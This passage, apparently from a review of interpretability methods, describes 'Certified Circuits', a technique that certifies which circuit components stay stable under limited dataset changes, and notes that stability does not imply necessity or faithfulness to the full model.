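*Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee. It runs an existing circuit search on many random subsets of the data and certifies which choices of components would stay the same if the dataset changed by a limited amount. The method addresses the sampling noise described earlier, works with any circuit search, and doesn't require verifying the network. But a component can be a stable choice without being necessary, and a stable circuit may still produce different outputs from the full model on inputs close to those in the dataset.
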